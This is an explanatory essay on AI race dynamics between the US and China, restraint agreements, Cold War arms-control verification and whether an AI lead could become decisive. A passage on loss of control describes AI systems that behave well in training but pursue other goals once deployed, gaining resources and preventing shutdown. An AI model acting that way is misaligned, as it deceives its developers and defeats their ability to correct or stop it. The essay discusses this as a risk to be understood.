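# Does the chance of a decisive AI advantage justify assuming the worst about rivals?

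## AI rivalry, decisive advantage and agreements to hold back

The United States and China lead the world in AI development, and many politicians, company heads and scholars describe them as rivals in a race to build AI more capable than people. The word "race" reflects a worry that the first state to build such AI could dominate every other state. If that is true, a government that agrees to slow down and trusts its rival to do the same takes an enormous risk, because a rival that cheats in secret might gain that dominance. Does the size of that risk justify assuming that the rival is cheating? Governments faced similar questions about bombers and missiles, often with equally poor evidence.

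### The AI in question

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring AGI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires it to match them on all cognitive tasks. The difference matters little because, according to the second paper, rivals could race to build any AI powerful enough to let its owner dominate others.

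Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) focuses on superintelligence because AGI might strengthen a country only gradually, as it spread through the economy, and rivals could then keep pace. But the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. AI that can do the work of AI researchers can help build a better successor, which is even better at building the next one, and thousands of copies can work at once. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think AI's role in AI engineering arguably already shows the early stages of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows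 for safety slowdown*. Nobody knows how far or how fast the loop would run.

Diplomats now use the word "superintelligence" more loosely. In September 2026 the White House said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). An official "super intelligence dialogue" is therefore about AI in general.

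Loss of control means that advanced AI acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop it. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour they like. Rendall and colleagues point out that developers can see what a system does to earn the reward, but largely cannot see why. A system may therefore behave well in training and pursue something else once deployed. Whatever it pursues, gaining more resources and preventing people from switching it off will usually help. Loss of control requires no malice. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position with that of ants on a site that an engineer with nothing against ants is about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI of some kind would emerge by 2043. They were guessing about something without precedent,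 but they know the technology.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage", or "decisive advantage" for short, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient "to achieve complete world domination" (p. 78). Whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the time and place. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

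Bostrom's standard is very high, and advocates of racing tend to use looser phrases. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the idea of a race, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of "robust military superiority". Mateusz, who examined these texts for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That seems hasty, because a state can be militarily superior to a nuclear-armed rival and still be unable to dictate to it. The case for assuming the worst depends on Bostrom's stronger sense because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, if the winner of a race cannot dominate the losers, they may eventually catch up, which makes losing much less frightening.

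### What a restraint agreement would limit

In a restraint agreement, rivals agree to slow, limit or stop the development of the most capable AI. Rendall and colleagues survey proposals that range from restricting only work on superintelligence to halting all work on the most advanced models worldwide. Others they survey would put development under an international agency or concentrate it in a single international project, much as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

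All of these limit what a state may build. The agreement Trump and Xi reached at Shenzhen in November 2026 concerns how AI is used. According to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Either country could keep that promise while building more capable AI as fast as it can. A restraint agreement also would not have to freeze the AI industry. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can pursue a general technological lead without a project to build superintelligence.

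Katzke and Futerman argue that even a state that might win a race to superintelligence has reasons to hold back. They grant, for the sake of argument, the racers' main assumption that superintelligence could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces. Such a system would also threaten the survival of the state that built it if that state lost control of it, and a hurried project leaves less time to prevent this. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to be subjugated would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. Even if the project escaped both dangers, it would give enormous power at home to whoever commanded the system, which could undermine the democracy it was meant to defend. A state that enters the race may also lose it.

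Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but fairly describe the drawbacks of restraint. AGI might cure diseases and raise incomes, and delay would postpone those benefits. Safety research may also depend on progress in AI, because researchers need capable systems to study and may come to need their help. In that case, a slowdown would delay safety research as well as the danger. Aschenbrenner added that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and that its government would then choose to use the lead that way. This is a strong argument against relying on a lead, but a weaker answer to the concern about delaying safety research. That concern is a reason to care how long an agreement lasts and what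 kinds of work it permits.

### Four outcomes and three dilemmas

Two rivals can each hold back or race, which gives four possible outcomes. Both may hold back, both may race, or either one may race alone, and it matters a great deal which one does. The table shows how one state would rank these outcomes in the two games that writers on AI rivalry use most often.

| Outcome for the state | What it can expect | Rank in a prisoner's dilemma | Rank in a trust dilemma |
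|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Slower progress, more time for safety, no race | Second | Best |
| It races alone | A chance of decisive advantage, with some risk of war and loss of control | Best | Second |
| Both race | An uncertain winner and a higher risk of war and loss of control | Third | Third |
| It holds back alone | A rival that may come to dominate it | Worst | Worst |

Both games grow out of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe. A country that builds a missile shield to protect its cities also weakens its neighbour's ability to retaliate, so the neighbour builds more missiles. This can happen even if neither wants a war. Similarly, an AI project that one government regards as insurance can look to another like a bid for domination.

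If the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would rather hold back together than race each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing in this form and then reject it.

In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. It is also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each will stay at his post if he trusts the other to stay, and will otherwise leave to chase a hare. Katzke and Futerman argue that a contest over superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

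As the table shows, the games differ only in the order of the top two outcomes. Which game applies depends on how attractive it would be to race alone. A government will put racing alone first if it expects to win cleanly and keep control of what it builds, but it may well prefer that nobody races, itself included, if it takes seriously the risk of losing control or of a preventive attack.

The choice of game also determines whether a state's beliefs about its rival matter. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, with no way to punish cheating, a state races even if it is certain that its rival is holding back, so it has no need to assume the worst. In a trust dilemma, the decision depends on how likely the state thinks its rival is to comply. The trust threshold is the lowest probability of compliance at which holding back is the better choice. So anyone who argues that a state should race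 *because* its rival may be racing has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that the state would rather hold back if it could be sure its rival would too.

Public debate often blurs the difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. Axios calls the position of the AI companies a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. Both points are also true of a trust dilemma. The companies face a prisoner's dilemma only if each would still race after the others had verifiably stopped. Employees of several of these companies have asked for a joint slowdown, which is some evidence against a prisoner's dilemma, although employees do not decide what their companies do, and states make their own decisions.

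### The argument and two replies

The argument for assuming the worst runs as follows.

1. A decisive advantage is possible: the first state to build much more capable AI could dominate all others.
2. A state cannot know well how far its rival has progressed.
3. Coming second could be irreversible, because the winner could stop the loser from ever catching up.
4. Therefore a state should plan as if its rival were racing, even on thin evidence.

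The conclusion is an example of worst-case planning, which means letting the most threatening possibility about a rival govern policy. The usual case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, includes the factual assumption that some other actor is racing or probably will. The argument above does not need that assumption. It relies on the state's ignorance and the size of the possible loss, which makes it very hard to refute. Reports that the rival has no secret project count for little against it, since a well-hidden project would lead to the same reports.

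The reasoning also leaves out how the rival will respond. Mateusz observes that a recommendation to build such AI first follows easily only if one assumes that nobody reacts to the United States. Both main replies start from this gap. The first is that the reasoning makes every restraint agreement unstable, because it applies equally to the rival, and two governments that each expect the other to cheat have little reason to comply. The second is that the reasoning brings about the race the state fears, because a state that speeds up to be safe gives its rival the best evidence yet that a race is on.

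Mateusz makes the second reply to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. To Rendall and colleagues, China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but they likewise fear that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep saying that it is.

Advocates of racing answer that China will race whatever the United States does. If they are right, both replies mostly fail, because there is no agreement to destabilise and no race left to provoke. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that any state can be certain of this, and add that a state's own conduct affects what its opponent does. The three premises do not establish how likely the rival is to hold back or how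 much that likelihood depends on what the first state does, so both still have to be estimated.

The question became practical in 2026, when two things happened. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, by Axios' count, urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. AsiaOne reported that Bessent returned from Shenzhen in November saying American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, so at least one of the two governments is discussing the shared dangers of AI while openly trying to stay ahead.

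## Why a hidden AI project might matter more than hidden missiles

During the Cold War, the superpowers signed treaties limiting missiles even though neither could be certain how many weapons the other had. Supporters of a restraint agreement on AI can point to those treaties as evidence that rivals can limit weapons despite some doubt about each other. Those who favor assuming the worst reply that a few hidden missiles would have made little difference, whereas a hidden AI project might let its owner dominate everyone else.

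### When a country had enough missiles

In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles underground, 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he said that 400 of these would destroy over a third of the Soviet Union's population and half of its industry if they reached it. He wanted the United States to be able to do this even after absorbing a surprise attack, an ability called a secure second strike.

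Suppose the Soviet Union had secretly built 100 extra missiles and, pessimistically, that its known forces could destroy half of the 2,200 American alert weapons in a surprise attack, leaving 1,100. If each hidden missile then destroyed one more weapon, 1,000 would survive, two and a half times the 400 that McNamara thought sufficient. Soviet leaders would have faced the ruin of their country with or without the hidden missiles. Those missiles could have reduced the American force below McNamara's level only if the known ones had already cut it to about 500.

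Assuming that each missile destroys one weapon is crude. A missile that hit an airfield might destroy several bombers, while one aimed at an underground silo would often miss. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who advised the White House on science, considered silos in an essay for Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960). If one missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two have a 75 per cent chance and four have about 94 per cent, so an attacker who wants to be sure must fire several at each one. Wiesner estimated that an attacker would need 1,000 missiles for a 90 per cent chance of reducing a protected force of 200 to 10. He warned that such results depend heavily on guesses about accuracy, but those would have to be very wrong for a hundred missiles to threaten a force as large as McNamara's.

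Each additional warhead would also have done less damage than the one before. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Pentagon studies reports that 100 American warheads of one megaton each would have killed 15 per cent of the Soviet population and destroyed 59 per cent of Soviet industry. A second hundred would have raised those figures only to 21 and 72 per cent. Losing a hundred warheads out of a thousand would therefore have done little to weaken the threat of retaliation.

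McNamara said, "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case," and his paper on strategic forces for the 1967 budget, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, tested those forces against a Soviet threat "higher than expected". He could prepare for that case by building enough weapons to retaliate. He believed, without being certain, that the Soviet Union was not trying to acquire the means to disarm the United States in a first strike, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because American forces would be able to retaliate whatever the Soviet Union intended. Preparing for the worst therefore took a finite number of weapons, and a government that had them could sign a treaty without trusting the other side very much.

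This stopping point was less firm than McNamara made it sound in his speech. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large, and that he could not have shown it to be necessary. In Bundy's account, quoted by the nuclear weapons policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), the Air Force wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000. The stopping point also depended on technology. In the same speech, recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara warned that a heavy American missile defence would drive the Soviet Union to build enough missiles to cancel it out. Later missiles carried several accurate warheads, so one missile could threaten several silos. Still, McNamara could say how many surviving weapons were enough, and he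 had several times that number.

### What might be different about AI

Extra missiles bring diminishing returns, but an AI project might give its owner little advantage for years and then a great deal at once. Rendall and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could have this effect. In the 2023 survey they cite, more than half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the usual pace, a state six months ahead would have a lead worth five years of ordinary progress. A secret project only slightly better than its rivals could therefore matter enormously if it reached the point where progress speeds up first.

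Cheating might also work faster with AI than with missiles. Breakout time, the time a cheating state needs to turn a violation into a decisive advantage, was long for missiles. Wiesner pointed out that after inventing a weapon, a state must still develop it, test it and usually produce it in quantity before it becomes a serious threat. By contrast, a state that has trained a powerful AI system can copy it without a production line, onto as many suitable chips as the state owns. It may already own many for lawful purposes.

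However, copying software would not by itself let a state dominate a rival. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues object that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. If dominance required new weapons, it would come only as fast as factories could build them, and the rival would get some of the warning it used to get with missiles. Breakout could be much faster if a cyberattack were enough. Nobody has measured the breakout time for superintelligence, and a government that cheated would not know it either. It would be gambling that its project would work, that it would keep control of the result and that it would finish before anyone noticed.

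The remaining difference is that AI capabilities are harder for a rival to observe. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. A satellite photograph can show a missile silo, but a photograph of a data centre reveals little about how capable the AI inside it is. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about which of them was ahead.

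The missile inspectors also had an easier task because, as Wiesner noted, they did not have to find every hidden missile. If many existed, a good chance of finding at least one was enough. Suppose that a search has only a 3 per cent chance of finding any particular missile. If 100 are hidden independently of one another, the search has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the violation is one AI project at one site, the same search has a 3 per cent chance of finding it. This comparison somewhat understates AI inspectors' chances, since a large project also buys chips, uses electricity and employs people who may talk, and any of these can give it away. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave fewer traces.

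McNamara's fixed requirement was that about 400 weapons get through. If a decisive AI advantage comes from being ahead, no fixed level of capability is enough, because a government can always imagine that a rival has a secret system slightly better than its own. Wiesner complained that each superpower was "running an arms race with itself", working harder and harder to maintain the same degree of security. A government that responded to every such suspicion about AI by building a better system might never be able to stop.

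The most plausible stopping point is a secure second strike, which some states already have. Such a state may not need to match its rival's AI, provided that AI cannot disarm it, and the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence that tried. If AI could disarm such states, they would have to create a new stopping point, as they did with missiles. Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to develop the theory of deterrence, recalls in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) that the United States took a couple of decades to bring the vulnerability of its forces under control. At first, a surprise attack could have destroyed its bombers and missiles on the ground, so adding more would not have made the country safe. Some of the writers whom Rendall and colleagues survey hope to develop forms of AI that favour defenders, which might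 create a stopping point as silos and submarines did for missiles. Researchers do not yet know whether this is possible.

### Cheating on trade and cheating on arms

The argument that some violations are too dangerous to risk is much older than the worry about AI. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, compared agreements on trade and money with agreements on arms. No world government enforces either kind, yet states cooperate extensively on economic matters. The lack of an enforcer therefore cannot alone explain why arms agreements are so difficult. Lipson cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's remark that conditions for cooperation are best when a state "will not suffer greatly if others exploit it" but would lose a great deal in the long run if cooperation collapsed. Lipson thinks these conditions are more common in economic affairs than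 in military ones.

If a government secretly subsidises its steelmakers, its trading partner loses some sales but can raise a tariff once it discovers the subsidy. Tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move, can sustain cooperation in this way for decades. Lipson notes that its stability depends on prompt retaliation. A state that gained a decisive advantage could prevent retaliation, so a game that both sides expected to play for decades might end after one round. In a prisoner's dilemma, that would remove the main reason not to cheat. In a trust dilemma, each side would have only one chance to judge the other correctly.

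The relevant measure is the exploitation loss, which is how much worse off a state is if it holds back while its rival races than if both race. With missiles, the loss was small as long as the second strike was secure. With AI, it might be very large, though probably smaller than it first appears, because a state that races can also lose the race or lose control of what it builds. Lipson also saw that fear makes the problem worse. As the superpowers grew more afraid of each other striking first, they found it harder to cooperate on nuclear forces, just when they most needed to.

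### A few bombs in a disarmed world

Arms control also has a case in which a small violation could be decisive. If every other state gave up its nuclear weapons, a state that secretly kept a few could threaten them without fear of nuclear retaliation. The hundred hidden missiles that would have made very little difference in 1967 would matter a great deal in that situation.

Wiesner saw that a treaty needs less inspection if it lets both sides keep large missile forces, because they can then tolerate more doubt about a small hidden force than if they had banned missiles altogether. Physical estimates of how much nuclear material a country had produced could be wrong by the equivalent of 50 to 500 large weapons. Wiesner therefore proposed starting with a limit instead of a ban. Each side might keep between 100 and 400 large nuclear weapons, enough to make a hidden stockpile useless for a surprise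 attack, and reduce them as inspectors proved reliable.

Allan Krass disagreed in a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He found no necessary connection between the number of weapons states keep and the amount of checking needed, and he thought total bans easier to verify than limits. One photograph of a banned missile proves a violation, whereas under a limit inspectors have to count the missiles. Krass and Wiesner can both be right, because Krass was concerned with how easily inspectors can recognise a violation and Wiesner with how much damage follows if they miss it. For AI, a flat ban on some kind of work may be easier to check than a ceiling on it, but missing a breach of the ban may still be more dangerous.

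Schelling gave the most pessimistic account of a disarmed world. He wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that only the fear of a whistle-blower could make hiding it risky. A responsible government would keep some for emergencies and would have to assume that other governments were doing the same. Schelling also doubted that "having" the bomb was a yes-or-no matter, and thought a more useful measure was a timetable of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon, which is similar to breakout time. The United States had needed about five years to build its first two bombs, but India, having already produced weapons, might need a few weeks or less. In a serious crisis, every former nuclear power would therefore rush to rearm, and the first to succeed could threaten or attack the others before they caught up. He called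 this "a nervous world" and preferred one with some nuclear weapons.

Governments had argued about this danger half a century earlier. Wiesner describes the Western view that, in a disarmed world without an international force, one state might build a dangerous nuclear arsenal before the others could react. The Soviets replied that others would detect a large secret build-up in time, and that great powers would keep an agreement if they preferred it to an arms race. The first Soviet point concerns breakout time, and the second amounts to saying that the powers were in a trust dilemma. Both arguments have close counterparts in the debate about AI.

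By Wiesner's account, Western governments withdrew their disarmament proposals in 1955 because some American experts increasingly feared that nobody could solve the problem of secret bomb stockpiles. The experts were right that the problem was unsolved, but Wiesner thought the withdrawal a tragedy because ballistic missiles and lighter hydrogen bombs soon made inspection even harder. If AI becomes easier to build on ordinary hardware, a government that postpones an agreement until inspection is perfect may also find that inspection has become harder.

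In some respects, AI restraint resembles total disarmament more than a limit on missiles. The knowledge would survive any agreement, the data centres that run permitted AI could serve a forbidden project, and a single violation might be enough to give a decisive advantage. But a state that had abolished its nuclear weapons would have nothing comparable with which to respond to a rival that cheated, while a state that held back on AI would still have its nuclear weapons and AI close to the best in existence, unless the agreement required it to give these up too. A hidden AI project is also an attempt to build something nobody has built before, whereas a hidden bomb is a finished weapon of a known type. AI restraint therefore falls between the two cases. It comes close to Schelling's nervous world only if superintelligence could quickly overcome a nuclear deterrent.

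### Catching a violation in time

Arms control never required certainty that a rival was complying. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) explains that no treaty is completely verifiable. American officials therefore asked whether they could detect "militarily significant" violations, those that might undermine the country's security, in time to respond. In the 1970s they called a treaty that passed this test adequately verifiable. The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification, which also covered lesser violations, arguing that a rival who cheated at will would do political damage even if the cheating carried no military risk. In practice the two standards were similar. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that he had high but not perfect confidence that the Soviet Union could not secretly deploy a militarily meaningful force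 of the intermediate-range missiles banned by a new treaty.

Krass concluded from almost forty years of experience that no other standard could keep a verification system working. He also observed that the standard had developed alongside the belief that small changes make no difference when both arsenals are already large. If that belief is false for AI, officials cannot simply reuse the old judgements about which violations are small enough to ignore.

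They can still borrow the test, which compares the breakout time with the time the cheated state needs to notice the violation, decide what it means and respond. Suppose that noticing takes four months, deciding takes two, and restarting a halted AI programme and catching up takes six, so the state needs a year in total. It can tolerate slow and imperfect inspectors if breakout takes three years, but if breakout takes six months, it will discover the cheating but respond too late. The Foreign Service Journal (2009), an American diplomats' magazine, includes the same requirement in its three questions for any treaty, asking whether remedies can reverse the damage from a violation soon enough.

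Deciding whether a suspicious activity matters may take longer than detecting it. Woolf stresses that analysts rarely deliver a clear answer, and that political leaders must judge whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it matters. With missiles, leaders could at least refer to calculations like Wiesner's, in which it took 1,000 missiles to threaten 200. There is no comparable figure for how much secret AI work would be dangerous.

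The judgement also depends on what officials assume about the other side. During the 1970s and 1980s, many Americans expected the Soviet Union to cheat, and Woolf reports that some imagined elaborate ways it might do so. Negotiators then sought monitoring provisions that would expose those schemes. So assuming the worst can help officials design an agreement as well as lead them to reject one. Other analysts thought detecting cheating would not matter because the United States would lack either the means or the will to respond.

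A government can prepare to respond to cheating on AI by keeping its researchers, chips and plans ready so that it can resume work at once. Schelling raises the possibility that former nuclear powers might deter one another this way, by making it known that they would promptly match any rearmament. But the same readiness would let a government break out quickly if it chose to cheat, so each side would have to fear a faster breakout by the other.

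## Whether advanced AI would give a decisive and lasting advantage

The case for assuming the worst depends on the premise that the first state to build much more capable AI could dominate all others. This premise contains four separate claims:

1. Someone can build AI this capable.
2. A lead in it would grow instead of eroding.
3. The leader could turn its lead into military dominance, even over a country with nuclear weapons.
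4. That dominance would last.

Mateusz separates the claim that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could build such AI soon enough to justify a huge national effort. People who accept the first often take the second for granted, but one can consistently believe the first and doubt the second. One can also doubt both and still fear a catastrophe, because AI might wreck the world order even if it couldn't reliably rearrange it in one country's favour.

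Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that many researchers and decision-makers expected AGI within ten years. Some company heads expected it sooner. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, thought human-level AI was probably three to five years away. But AI that could dominate other states might have to be far more capable than AGI.

### How a lead could grow

Suppose two states improve their AI at the same speed and one is six months ahead. The leader then builds AI that can do most of its researchers' work, and its research goes four times as fast. The follower needs another six months to reach the same point. In that time the leader makes what would have been two years of progress at the old pace, so its lead grows from six months of ordinary progress to two years. Once the follower's research speeds up too, the gap stops growing, unless the leader's better AI has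 made its research even faster by then.

The fourfold figure comes from *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Published estimates of the speed-up range from threefold to sixfold. Better software has recently had the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months, so the leader in this example would begin with the equivalent of twice the follower's computing power and end with sixteen times as much.

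Whether research would keep accelerating, in what is called an intelligence explosion, depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first improvement takes six months, and each improvement doubles the speed at which AI does research. If each one needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes four and a half months and the third less than three and a half. But if each needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third more than thirteen, even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

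Even AI that does most of the research may speed it up only moderately, because the slowest work limits the overall speed. If AI did 80 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only five times as fast.

For the same reason, writing eight times as much code does not make research eight times as fast. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In the *Notes* of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

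In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models since 2022, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

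OpenAI's sudden improvement might be the start of an intelligence explosion, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's explanation, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas its researchers had accumulated, and then used computing power it already had. That would produce a sudden improvement without AI having done much of the research. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know that it is true.

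Other measures also give reason for caution. The sudden change in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broader indexes of AI capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing at length before they answer. Pretraining loss can also miss real progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes an earlier burst of progress that coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning, though one of its four measures showed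 no acceleration. New methods can evidently produce a burst of progress without a self-sustaining loop.

Still, people inside the companies take the loop seriously. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when OpenAI described this acceleration in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. AI companies' commercial reasons to exaggerate their progress do not explain a request for rules that would slow them down. At Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* against letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

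The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but does not yet show that the process can sustain itself. It provides even less information about whether leads are growing. Kaplan's charts show loss falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if both are accelerating, neither is necessarily getting further ahead.

### How a lead could shrink

A follower can catch up in several ways without repeating the leader's research. The quickest is theft. A trained model is a file, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing one. They place the companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers. Reaching level four or five would probably take much longer than a few months. In the example above, a follower that stole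 the leader's newest model would close most of the two-year gap at once, if it had enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it.

A follower can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, which needs only ordinary access to the stronger model. Even without copying, catching up may be easier than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so the leader needs more and more of both for each further step. A follower that feared subjugation could also sabotage the leader's data centres, which would reduce the lead without improving the follower's own AI.

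Ideas may spread even faster than models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR as saying that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently rather than from having more of it. Building data centres takes years and billions of dollars, but a researcher who changes jobs can take an efficient training method along.

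However, much of what we know about catching up comes from a period when companies sold access to their best models and published a good deal. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's loss figures even though they showed competitors where the company stood. A secret government project would publish and sell nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves cite the movement of researchers between countries and the release of many advanced models for anyone to download as evidence that no race to AGI is under way. Both would probably stop in a real race. AI might also make the leader's computers much harder to break into. Past leads may therefore have eroded faster than a secret lead would.

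A leader must also put its AI to use before rivals catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends mostly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

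### When a head start becomes permanent

Sytsma's RAND study tries to establish when a lead is temporary, which it calls a first-mover advantage, and when it is self-reinforcing, which it calls a decisive economic advantage. The second term refers to wealth and productivity, so it is weaker than a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense. A state could have an economy many times larger than its rival's and still be unable to give that rival orders.

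The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower, and in some cases a fourth, in capital. The technology gap, *T*, measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, *D*, measures how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI, and the hardware gap measures how much more equipment the leader has to run it on. When chips are plentiful and any initial head start has ended, hardware does not hold back deployment, and *T* and *D* change each year as follows:

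change in *T* = *aT* + *bD*

change in *D* = *cT* + *dD*

The number *a* is negative if the follower copies the leader's technology faster than the leader extends it, and positive if better AI helps the leader build better AI. The number *b* measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and *c* measures how much better technology encourages wider use. The number *d* is negative because the follower gradually adopts AI too. A lead fades if *a* + *d* < 0 and *ad* > *bc*, which means the follower's copying and adoption must outweigh the feedback between better technology and wider use.

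In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *d* are both −0.25, which would halve each gap in less than three years if nothing else affected it. With *b* at 0.05 and *c* at 0.1, *ad* is 0.0625 and *bc* is only 0.005, so the lead disappears. In another example, the follower copies almost as quickly, with *a* and *d* at −0.2, but *b* and *c* are both 0.9. Here *ad* is 0.04 and *bc* is 0.81, so even a tiny lead grows, without any intelligence explosion. If there is an intelligence explosion, *a* is positive, which makes *ad* negative, and every lead grows.

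A shortage of chips limits how widely the leader can use AI, but it can also hold the follower back. A richer leader can buy more chips and build more data centres, learn from the extra use, and become richer still.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different inputs, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the lead faded. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead was growing, but so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer. A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead faded, but it made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a two-year one.

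These are not probabilities for the real world. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed from the start that better AI builds better AI. In those runs no lead could fade, and 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap came from this group. The study shows that an intelligence explosion would matter enormously, but it does not estimate how likely one is.

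Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, which is far from a sudden takeover. But waiting made the gap harder to prevent. Sytsma tested a follower that restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its technical progress, but only once the leader was already five times richer. A medium-strength effort prevented the hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion but in only 6 per cent of those with one. With an intelligence explosion, the strongest effort succeeded in 12 per cent of runs, or about 25 per cent if it began early.

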